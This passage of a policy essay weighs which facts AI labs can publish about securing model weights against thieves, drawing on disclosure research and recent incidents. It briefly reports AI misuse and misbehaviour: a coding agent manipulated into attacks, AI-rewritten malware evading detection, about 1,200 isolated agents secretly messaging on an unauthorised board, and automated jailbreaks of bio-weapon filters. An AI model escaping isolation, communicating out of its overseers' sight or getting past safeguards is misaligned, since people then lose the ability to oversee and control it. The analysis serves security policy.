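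The other case concerns Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone companies. The intrusions became public in the autumn of 2024. The hackers obtained call records and, for some targets, the content of calls and messages. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of that year that they had contained the problem. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted evidence. In 2025 she asked the two companies for security assessments of their networks by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The companies did not provide them. She then asked Mandiant, which also refused, apparently at the companies' direction. In February 2026 she asked the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, to call both chief executives to a hearing because she still had not seen the assessments.

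The carriers had a legitimate reason to be cautious, since such assessments list weaknesses and congressional offices can leak. But Cantwell wanted to know whether the intruders were gone, and a short statement from Mandiant that listed no weaknesses might have largely answered that. Any hackers who remained already knew the answer. So Premise 3 holds even for a fairly powerful policymaker when she belongs to the minority party and cannot issue a subpoena alone.

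Regulators meanwhile had to make a decision for which this information matters. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. The majority thought the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to improvements that the carriers had voluntarily agreed to make. The public could not compare those improvements with the assessments, which the carriers had kept to themselves. The Review Board, which had begun an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, might have told the public more, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

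### Whether outsiders would use the information

None of this shows that outsiders would make better decisions if labs told them more. They might not understand the information. RAND's experts disagreed about which defences would stop the strongest attackers, so an ordinary investor can't be expected to estimate the probability of theft from a description of defences.

That is a good reason to doubt the value of disclosing technical detail, but a weaker one to doubt the value of disclosing a lab's overall security posture. Anyone can understand that a hired team of attackers reached a copy of the weights, or that a lab does not expect to stop a foreign intelligence service. Readers can also rely on others to interpret the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and published what he thought mattered. Such intermediaries make mistakes.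 He concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later Amodei announced that Anthropic was starting its next training run at least six weeks late.

Disclosures also tend to turn into boilerplate, since companies write them partly to avoid lawsuits and copy each other's wording. Mowshowitz thinks most of what such prospectuses contain is repetitive and unread, but that the important parts still matter. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) provide some evidence for this in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*. They found that American firms facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the information into account.

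A passage about a lab's security is informative if a lab with much better security would not have written it. Any lab can write that states might try to steal its models, so that statement reveals almost nothing about a particular lab. Only a lab that was dissatisfied with its security would have reported delaying its main product to improve that security. The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes are harder to classify. One is more than a hundred pages long and has about two pages on the security of model weights, alongside an appendix that the company redacted.

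The most serious doubt is whether public knowledge would change anything. After Salt Typhoon, everyone who followed the news knew that Chinese hackers had been inside the telephone network, and the government still dropped the security duty it had just announced. Neither Aschenbrenner's widely read essays nor Amodei's open statement that thieves might be succeeding produced a binding security standard at the time.

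Information about lab security is useful to a policymaker only if it could change a decision. Suppose a government is considering a mandatory standard that, using invented numbers, would prevent 30 units of harm if the labs' security is weak and only 2 if it is already strong. The government thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it expects the standard to prevent 16 units of harm.

| Cost of the standard | Best choice without knowing | Net benefit without knowing | Net benefit if the government finds out first | Value of finding out |
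|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require it | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | Require it | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | Do not require it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | Do not require it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the standard is very cheap or very expensive, the government should make the same decision whatever it learns. Information is most valuable when the decision is close, as it seems to be for AI security. SL4 and SL5 would take time and money that matter to a lab in a race, and the damage from a stolen model could be very large. The table assumes that the government acts on what it learns.

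Research on data breaches, a neighbouring field, offers better evidence on whether disclosure changes behaviour. From 2003, American states began requiring companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. The states adopted these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states still without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found a reduction of less than 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

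The true effect could be larger. People who receive a notice may become more likely to report a theft, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Large companies also tend to notify all their customers once a few states require it, so the laws partly affected the comparison states too. Even so, the effect is modest. If it were the same for the theft of AI models, a 50 per cent chance of losing a leading model would fall to about 47 per cent.

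The benefit that Romanosky and colleagues measured may not carry over to AI labs at all. A breach law can work by pushing companies to improve security or by letting people protect themselves, and the study could not fully separate the two effects. Someone who learns that a shop has lost her card number can cancel the card, but she can do nothing comparable when a lab loses a model, so only the pressure on companies would remain. However, breach laws require companies to admit a loss, not to describe their defences, so the measured benefit came without publication of technical detail.

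Restaurant hygiene grades provide a second test, closer to publishing a lab's security level. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They traced the apparent fall in admissions to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region and found no convincing sign that the grades had made people healthier. A lab that had to publish a security level might similarly learn to satisfy the graders without becoming much harder to steal from.

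Microsoft's conduct after the Review Board's report is more encouraging. The Board had publicly called the company's security culture inadequate, and in May 2024 Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The change cannot be credited to the report alone, because Microsoft had started a security programme the previous November and was also recovering from the Russian intrusion. Still, the announcement came only a month after the Board's detailed, independent criticism, whereas Microsoft had earlier taken months to correct one web page.

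It is less certain how hard investors would press a lab, because they bear only part of the loss. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, roughly the valuation people expected for Anthropic, and the theft of its best model would cut that by 20 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of theft should then lower the share price by 0.4 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance should lower it by 4 per cent. Learning whether the lab's security was good or terrible would therefore change an investor's valuation by less than half of what Anthropic's shares gained in one day. The difference would matter far more to people who might be attacked with the stolen model, but they can't press the lab by selling shares.

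Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for policymakers, who can impose a standard or pay for protection and could decide either way. It is plausible for investors when a disclosure is specific, although their interest in security is narrower than the public's. Members of the public can use a plain statement of a lab's security posture when they decide what to support, but they can rarely act on it directly. They benefit mostly by putting pressure on policymakers and investors.

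## What less capable attackers gain from published detail

There is a good case against premise 5, which is that publication would not help other attackers enough to outweigh its benefit. A criminal gang cannot stay inside a network for years or assign hundreds of people to one target, as a top-tier intelligence service can. It may never find out how a lab protects its weights unless the lab publishes an account, which the gang could read in an afternoon.

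If mapping a lab's defences costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, that is twice the whole budget of an OC3 operation and 200 times that of an OC2 operation. Publishing the details saves a state a little money, but it gives the gang information it could not have afforded to gather. The gang also has months at most to work with.

RAND also places insiders in OC3. A disgruntled researcher already has a badge and a password, but he may know only how his own team's systems work. He could learn from a published account of the whole network which of his permissions matter and which parts of it the lab monitors.

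### How much a map helps

A gang that knows a lab's layout still has to reach the model weights and get them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft has three steps: learning the layout, reaching the weights, and removing them unnoticed. A gang's chances at these steps are 5, 20 and 10 per cent, and a top-tier intelligence service's are 80, 80 and 50 per cent. Multiplied together, the gang has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the model and the service has a 32 per cent chance. If the lab publishes its layout, both are certain to complete the first step.

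| Attackers | Chance of theft if the lab is silent | Chance if it publishes its layout | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-tier service | 32% | 40% | 8 |
| One gang | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Ten gangs, acting independently | 1.0% | 18.3% | 17.3 |
| Ten gangs, against a lab ten times better at stopping the removal of data | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.9 |

Publication makes a single gang 20 times more likely to succeed, but it adds fewer percentage points to the gang's chance of success than to a top-tier service's. The larger danger comes from the number of gangs. Ten of them together gain about twice as much from publication as one top-tier service does, and there are presumably more than ten skilled gangs in the world.

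However, the gangs' chances of success are probably not independent. They use similar tools, so a defence that stops one will usually stop others, and the lab can learn from the first attempt. If all ten succeeded or failed together, publication would add only 1.9 points, so the true figure is between 1.9 and 17.3.

The last row matters more for policy. Published detail helps gangs most when a lab's other defences against them are weak. A lab that has really reached SL3 should stop most gangs without the secrecy that RAND adds at SL4, so it should not depend much on hiding its layout from them. A lab below SL3 may depend heavily on hiding it.

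### Selling stolen weights

A gang can profit from stealing a model it has no use for by selling the weights. Training a leading model costs many times more than an OC3 operation, so the gang could charge a small fraction of the training cost and still make a large profit. It could also sell the same file to several buyers.

If a gang sells stolen weights to a foreign government, that government gets them without having to steal them itself. The harm figure for mid-tier attackers in the earlier worked example would then rise from 3 towards the 10 assigned to top-tier services. Resale also weakens the argument that secrecy is useless against states. Even if a top-tier service already knows a lab's defences, it may fail to get past them, and hiding the defences from gangs makes it less likely that the service can buy the weights instead.

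No sale of a leading lab's stolen weights appears to have become public, but there are signs of demand for them. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities, mainly by distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent. If the accusation is true, a company that went to so much trouble for a model's answers would presumably value its weights too.

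Thieves would still find it difficult to sell stolen weights. They would have to prove that the file was genuine without giving it away, and find a buyer who would not report them. A large company might consider stolen weights a much greater legal risk than false accounts. The price would fall each time somebody released a better model. A government could remove some of these obstacles by approaching the thieves itself, or by hiring them beforehand.

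### Attacks on published software flaws

Nobody appears to have measured what happens when an AI lab describes its defences. The closest evidence is about software flaws, because researchers can compare attacks on public flaws with attacks on those still secret.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) searched the traffic of 14 decoy computers, known as honeypots, for attempts to exploit 328 flaws they had chosen at random from a public database. The traffic came from nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws became public only during or after those months, so the researchers could see whether anyone had attacked them while they were secret.

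The study compared the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next with the change in attacks on secret flaws. By this estimate, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Nearly all of the increase came from the first three of eight comparisons, and in each of these the standard error, a measure of chance variation, was about as large as the estimate. A second method, which allowed for lasting differences between individual flaws, gave an increase of only 0.11. Publication plausibly increases attacks, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, especially because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws.

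One detail in the data that is more informative about labs is that attackers did not always wait for publication. The researchers recorded 153 cases of a flaw under attack during one of the periods, and in 37 of them the flaw was still secret. Honeypots mostly attract unsophisticated attacks, so even some fairly weak attackers evidently learn things nobody has published.

Second, attacks began on average 40 days after publication if no patch existed, but after 16 days if a patch came out with the announcement. Arora and colleagues thought the patch showed attackers what was wrong. Similarly, a lab that describes a repair in detail may help attackers against other labs that have not repaired the same fault.

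*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the study by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham mentioned earlier, used much more data. It drew on 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for the LSE Business Review, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016). The alerts date from 2006 and 2007. The researchers compared flaws announced to everyone at the same time with flaws that the discoverer had first reported privately, usually to the software's maker.

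Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was greater when many flaws came out together and security teams were busy. An earlier version of the work, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), described the increase in spread as slight.

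The researchers inferred from how early the attacks ended that full disclosure also makes firms protect themselves faster, and they did not conclude that private reporting is better. But this benefit depends on many users needing to hear about a flaw and install a fix. A lab's own network has no such users, so the benefit applies poorly to it. The common argument that open software is safer because outsiders can find and fix its faults also applies poorly to such a network.

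The unchanged total number of attacks is also little reassurance to a lab, because if its weights are stolen in the first week, fewer attacks in the tenth week don't help. Timing may not matter much to a firm that suffers repeated small attacks.

An unrepaired flaw is about the most dangerous technical detail anyone could publish, and nobody is asking labs to publish theirs. A description of how a lab divides up its network would probably help attackers less. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that honeypots do not record attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a thief who wants a leading model will aim at a particular lab.

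### Attacks on companies that disclose

Companies' annual reports are closer to what a lab might publish. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, asked whether American firms that mention having trade secrets, without revealing what they are, are more likely to suffer data theft afterwards.

*Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2018), a University of Kansas news release, reports that the probability of a breach was on average more than 30 per cent higher for firms that mentioned trade secrets. The sample had 39,992 yearly observations of 7,462 firms between 2007 and 2015, with 591 reported breaches at 318 of the firms. That is about 1.5 breaches per 100 yearly observations, so an increase of 30 per cent means roughly four more breaches per 1,000.

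Firms with trade secrets have more to steal, and thieves might find them whether or not they mention those secrets. Ettredge and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by comparing each firm with itself over time and by matching similar firms, among other tests, and the result held. These tests help, but a firm may start to mention trade secrets in the same year that it develops something valuable, so comparing it with its own past cannot fully separate the effect of the mention from the effect of having the secret. The sample also contains only breaches that became public.

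Even if the mention itself attracts thieves, it can hardly matter for OpenAI or Anthropic, because thieves already know that they have something to steal. The association was stronger among younger firms and those with fewer employees, perhaps because thieves would otherwise have overlooked some of them. The study is relevant to labs mainly because it suggests that some attackers use companies' disclosures to choose targets. If so, they might also look for a lab that admits to weak security.

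Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, studied what companies wrote about security risks in their annual reports. They published a later version of the paper in a journal in 2013. Their sample included 62 companies whose breaches the press had reported between 1997 and 2008, and another 62 with no reported breach. They found 77 passages about security risks in the reports. A program grouped the passages by vocabulary and used the groups to predict which companies would have a reported breach.

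The predictions were right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent if every passage had been predicted to precede a breach. Passages with words for action, such as "prevent" and "implement", tended to come from companies with no later breach in the news, while passages that only listed general dangers tended to come from companies that had one. The 77 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the number of groups that produced the fewest errors and tested each version on only about 15 passages.

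If mentioning protective measures attracted thieves, one would expect the companies that mentioned them to have more breaches, not fewer. But companies with good security also have more measures to mention, so the study cannot show that disclosure is harmless, let alone that it prevents breaches. The passages were also much too general to guide an intruder. The study therefore gives no reason to publish technical detail, but it suggests that a company can say something informative about its security in similarly general terms without obvious harm.

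### What AI changes

These four studies used data from before attackers could give much of their work to AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. BISI, a British research institute, says the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including reconnaissance, without human involvement.

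A state's hackers could have done this work themselves, though more slowly. For premise 5, it matters more whether weaker attackers can now do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence that they can. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations it describes, and The Straits Times reports that the humans often only supervised.

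CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the report's conclusion that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A political hacker using stolen access keys, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". In a separate study of 832 banned accounts, covering March 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic questioned whether technical sophistication indicates how dangerous an attacker is.

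Anthropic can describe only the attackers it catches using its models. It also chose which cases to include, so "most of the operations" does not mean most cyberattacks. Still, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that some attackers without a state's resources can now run operations that once required them. None of the published cases shows such an attacker stealing a leading lab's weights.

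Automated reconnaissance reduces the value of secrecy against mid-tier attackers. An AI agent can examine a lab's internet-facing systems, identify its suppliers and read what its employees have written online, work that once took a person weeks. It can also learn from repeated failure. One group in the September report, whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, allegedly used AI to build a system that noticed when security software had flagged its malware, then rewrote the code until it escaped detection. An attacker with such a system does not need the defender to publish its detection rules.

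However, the method works only where the attacker can see whether he has failed. Anyone can buy ordinary security software and test malware against it, but an intruder can't tell whether a lab's internal monitoring, like Swire's hidden camera, has detected him until someone expels him. An agent that explores the network also still risks setting off an alert. AI therefore helps attackers much more with discovering what is visible from outside than with discovering how a lab protects its weights.

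AI also makes published detail more useful to attackers. Ten years ago, a gang that found a network diagram might have had nobody who could turn it into a plan of attack. A model can now explain the diagram, compare it with job advertisements and suppliers' press releases, and help the gang build a copy of the network to practise on. Facts that seem harmless separately may reveal the layout when a model combines them. A lab cannot withdraw what it has published, so it has to consider what models could work out from it two years from now.

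AI can make publishing a fact less harmful by helping attackers discover it anyway, but more harmful by helping them do more damage with it. If AI halves the chance that an attacker would never have learned the fact without publication, publishing it becomes less harmful unless AI also at least doubles the damage he does with it.

AI probably makes secrecy nearly worthless for facts that an AI agent can discover from outside, such as which email provider a lab uses. But it has probably helped attackers only a little in learning the layout of an isolated network that holds the weights, while making a leaked or published plan of that network much easier to use. So AI seems to strengthen the case for secrecy about the details that labs most want to hide.

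Defenders can also use AI, and Anthropic's repair of more than 18,000 security issues suggests that it can find many. But an essay for the think tank IFP warns that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to evaluate and approve them first. The essay, whose authors also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, predicts that AI will particularly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

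### How to find out which effect is larger

An experiment could measure how AI changes the value of a published account. Researchers would build identical copies of a network like a lab's, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues did for their study of decoys, and ask teams with a gang's budget to steal a file from it. They would randomly give some teams a realistic account of the defences, and some teams AI agents. The account's value is the difference it makes to the teams' success rate. The following results are invented.

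| Teams | Success without the account | Success with the account | Gain from the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| AI, if it mostly finds the same facts by itself | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| AI, if it mostly helps teams use the account | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

In the second row, AI makes the network much less safe but makes publication less harmful. Someone who looked only at the success rate with the account might wrongly blame the account for most of the danger. In the third row, AI makes publication much more harmful.

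Such an experiment would need many attempts. With 100 attempts in each group, the standard error of the 3-point gain would be nearly 7 points, so the result would show very little. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error would be about 2 points. Researchers could run that many if AI agents did most of the work, but they could hardly hire enough people for the row without AI. The experiment would also need realistic monitoring and a penalty for detection, because without them, AI agents may explore much more freely than a real gang would.

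Anthropic already has data that could help test the mid-tier objection. In its study of banned accounts, it classified attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that lists scanning a target's systems separately from searching a target's own websites. If attackers who use AI mostly scan, published accounts may matter less than the objection suggests. If they often give the model their targets' own documents and then succeed, the objection becomes stronger. The test would miss attackers who read the documents without the model's help.

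### What a gang learns from a statement of security posture

In these arguments, what helps a gang is almost all technical detail, such as where the weights are, which products protect them and what sets off an alarm. Security posture includes none of this. Suppose a lab announces that testers with a gang's resources failed to reach its weights, and that it does not expect to stop a top-priority operation by a state. A gang could not plan a break-in from this, and AI would not help much because the statement contains so little to analyse. The announcement might even persuade the gang to try somewhere else.

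Premise 5 is therefore probably false for detailed accounts of how a lab protects its weights, but true for most statements of posture. The main exception is a statement in which a lab would have to admit that it cannot stop gangs. Gangs could then spend their limited budgets on attacking that lab, and the study of trade secrets suggests that some thieves do choose targets this way. Even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, more of them would be aimed at the lab least able to stop them.

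Criminal syndicates may already be able to infer from published detail that a lab's security would not stop them. The IFP essay pointed out that Google DeepMind then planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Any syndicate could have read Google DeepMind's framework and reached the same conclusion. No resulting theft has become public, but this is only weak evidence that publishing the level was harmless.

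A lab can often avoid the problem by improving its defences before it describes them. According to *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, critics of rules that require companies to report incidents promptly worry that a report may reveal weaknesses before the company has dealt with them, and so attract further attacks. But waiting a few weeks would not solve this for a lab that needs a year to become safe from gangs. The lab has a good reason not to publicise its weakness during that year, which is also when a government would most need to know about it.

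## Which facts about a lab's security can be published

A lab can decide separately whether to publish each fact about its security, and the facts differ greatly in who could use them. If it had to publish either everything or nothing, it should probably publish nothing, because a list of its unrepaired weaknesses could do more harm than all the other facts do good. The table below sorts the facts into eight kinds. "The public" includes investors and any policymakers who get no private briefing. The ratings of who would gain from each kind are the author's judgements, based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has measured these gains.

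| Kind of fact | Gain to a top-tier service | Gain to a mid-tier attacker | Gain to the public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker level the lab claims to withstand | Little | Little | Large | Outsiders can hold the lab to it, and it describes no defence. |
| Attackers it says it cannot stop | Little | Little, unless gangs are among them | Large | States can judge this for themselves, but gangs may choose targets by it. |
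| Results of outside tests | Little | Some, until the lab repairs the faults | Large | They are the best check on the lab's own opinion. |
| Past incidents | Little | Little, once the lab has closed the route | Large | They show how the defences worked in practice. |
| Spending and staffing | Little | Little | Some | They show effort but not success. |
| Types of control in use | Some | Some | Some | Specialists can compare them with a standard, and attackers can prepare for them. |
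| Architecture | Large, unless it already has lasting access | Large | Little | It spares an intruder the risk of exploring. |
| Settings, detection rules and unrepaired weaknesses | Large | Large | Little | An attacker can use them directly. |

Based on these ratings, a lab should normally publish the security level it claims, its exclusions, test results, incidents and staffing. It should describe its types of control only in general terms and keep the rest private.

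The ratings can change over time, so a lab may be able to publish a fact in six months that it cannot publish today. A weakness is very dangerous to reveal while it exists, but after repairing it, the lab can usually report it as a test result or a past incident. The lab should still leave out details that would help attackers exploit the same weakness at other labs.

Staffing figures are safe to publish but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent expected under its standard. A year earlier the company had put the share at around 8 per cent. The number of security staff may still have risen, because Anthropic was growing quickly, and the two counts may have used different definitions.

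It is harder to say whether a lab can safely publish the types of control it uses. The same document mentions more than 100 new controls and describes a few of them. A second person must approve an employee's access to the weights, company laptops run only approved software, and decoys help to reveal intruders. A competent attacker would expect most of this. But Anthropic also called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and said it expected to tighten them "over time" until a thief could hardly remove the weights before anyone noticed, which revealed that the limits were not yet that strict. The admission probably did little harm because it did not include the limit itself, but it shows how easily a lab can reveal gaps in its security when it describes its controls.

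### The attackers Anthropic excludes

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was unusually explicit about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard should stop. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with well-known methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason was that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reason does not address whether they would want to steal the weights.

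Anthropic changed its policy's wording on insiders on 14 May 2025. Until then, according to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An insider therefore needs no special skill to count as sophisticated. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections.

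Critics replied that the change might be large, because outsiders did not know how many employees could request such access. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes these employees may also exclude a gang that has stolen one of their passwords. The timing also made critics suspect that Anthropic could not have met the old wording. That suspicion may be wrong, but outsiders cannot check it from anything Anthropic has published.

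In November 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, used the published wording to argue that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. His argument had four steps:

- The standard covers corporate espionage teams.
- Anthropic's weights run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- A team at one of those companies, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.
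- Anthropic therefore does not withstand every attacker it claims to withstand.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the May revision had excluded this threat, since people with authorised access at a cloud company count as insiders. He also doubted that such companies would try to steal from a partner. Habryka thought few readers would understand "insider" that way. He estimated that the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access, and said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

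The published exclusions probably gave attackers little. A top-tier intelligence service would have assumed that a company founded in 2021 had not built its defences to stop it, and a gang would already have known that people with access to the weights are worth bribing. The public gained much more, because a claimed security level can mislead readers who don't know what it excludes. Without the exclusions, readers would have had only Anthropic's announcement, which described ASL-3 as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". They could not have known that the standard left out the ten most capable of those attackers, as well as many insiders.

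Anthropic could also have settled part of the dispute by publishing the number of insiders in the excluded group. A gang could do little with that number without names or job titles.

The current policy, version 3.4, keeps ASL-3 but recommends much more for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once models can automate AI research, labs should ensure that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access cannot get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The necessary restrictions would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. GovAI points out that the old policy presented some of these industry recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Readers could notice the change because both versions are public.

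### A security target that slips

A lab that publishes a target date may later have to admit a delay, which reveals to attackers that a defence is still missing. In a mild example from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to finish the first phase of a project by 15 May. This phase involved listing the components and estimating the costs of running its main work under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September because it wanted to use the staff for more general improvements. The target was never formally overdue, although the work finished four and a half months later than first planned.

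In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it needed, but had not concentrated on physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, so a reader can compare the goal with the result. The project was supposed to include physical controls, but the deadline applied only to the inventory and a preliminary cost analysis. It is defensible for Anthropic to call the goal completed, but an outsider can see why someone might disagree.

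Criminals learned almost nothing useful from this slip. Isolated networks are mainly a defence against the best-resourced attackers, who would probably discover on their own that a lab lacks them. If a lab instead announced that it was four months late in closing old contractor accounts, a gang could use that fact at once, and would know from the new date how long it had.

A lab should therefore publish an overdue security target, along with its old and new dates, if only top-tier intelligence services could exploit the gap. If criminal gangs could exploit it too, the lab should close the gap first and then report how late it was.

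Vague targets are a greater problem for readers. Anthropic's main security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, so the company could count the goal as met with several unfinished. A lab could publish how many improvements are on its list and how many it has finished. An attacker who read "31 of 40" would not learn which nine were left.

### A success rate without a method

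When outside testers try to steal a lab's weights, the lab can publish how often they succeeded without revealing how they did it. The public mainly needs the success rate, which is less useful to an attacker than the method.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that outside auditors had made "important suggestions" about its ASL-3 controls and that it hired expert testers to simulate attacks, but it did not say how often the testers succeeded. It has published such results for the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic compared an automated system for getting past the filters with people who were offered rewards for doing the same, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests lasted weeks or months.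 Anthropic reported these results without publishing the successful prompts, and it could report tests of the security of its model weights in the same way.

A success rate means little without the conditions of the test. Readers need to know the testers' budget and time, whether they started with an employee's password, how far they got, whether the security team noticed, and how many attempts they made. Five independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time even if each had a 45 per cent chance of success (0.55^5). Twenty would all fail about as often if each had a 14 per cent chance (0.86^20). Labs are unlikely to commission enough full-scale tests to show that theft is very improbable, but successes in just a few tests can easily show otherwise.

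A high success rate could also attract gangs. If testers with a gang's budget reached the weights in three of five attempts, the lab should fix the flaws they found and repeat the test before publishing either result. It should then publish both, because a lab that reports only the second test can keep testing until it gets a good result. An outside team could prevent this by announcing the test in advance and promising to publish the success rate within, say, a year.

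### An incident report

In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the report set out plans to improve security around such models, and OpenAI also published an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR wrote that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised.

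The public learned from this that one defence, the isolation of the agents, had failed. The facts reported here do not include how that isolation was configured or which rules should have raised an alarm. They also reveal little about theft, because the agents started inside OpenAI's systems and got out. Even a complete account of the incident would not show whether a thief could get in and reach the weights.

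Anthropic's disclosures that summer show that a policymaker can learn a lot from a few dates. On 30 July the company reported that its models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and that an error in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic later answered questions from Greg Casar, a member of Congress, whose office drew on the answers in a follow-up letter. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concluded that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

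Anthropic might have found them eventually, but the criticism is fair and required no technical detail. The dates would be much less useful to attackers, since they concern test environments the company had already begun to review.

The time a lab takes to detect an intrusion targeting its model weights would be more sensitive. A thief who knows that a lab usually takes three weeks to notice an intruder knows how long he has. A lab should probably publish that figure only after it has become much faster at detecting intruders.

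### Facts that combine

The table rates each fact separately, but an attacker can combine facts that are harmless on their own to uncover a secret. This is the *mosaic objection*. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) described how American agencies had used it to refuse requests for documents. In 2003, for example, a federal appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the 11 September 2001 attacks, partly because a full list might show terrorists how the investigation was going. Pozen thought the theory was essentially valid, but that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and invited abuse.

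AI makes the objection stronger, because models can combine the separate facts. The usual reply is that the objection applies to every fact, since any of them might be the one an attacker lacks, including a job advertisement, a conference talk or the name of a cloud provider. Labs publish all of these, so they evidently don't apply the objection consistently. A job advertisement that asks for experience with a particular security product may help an intruder more than a statement that the lab cannot stop foreign intelligence services.

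A lab could use simple arithmetic to help decide where to stop publishing facts about its security. Suppose a gang needs four facts to plan a theft and has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each one unaided.

| Facts the lab publishes | Chance that the gang has all four |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| One | 0.8% |
| Two | 4% |
| Three | 20% |
| All four | 100% |

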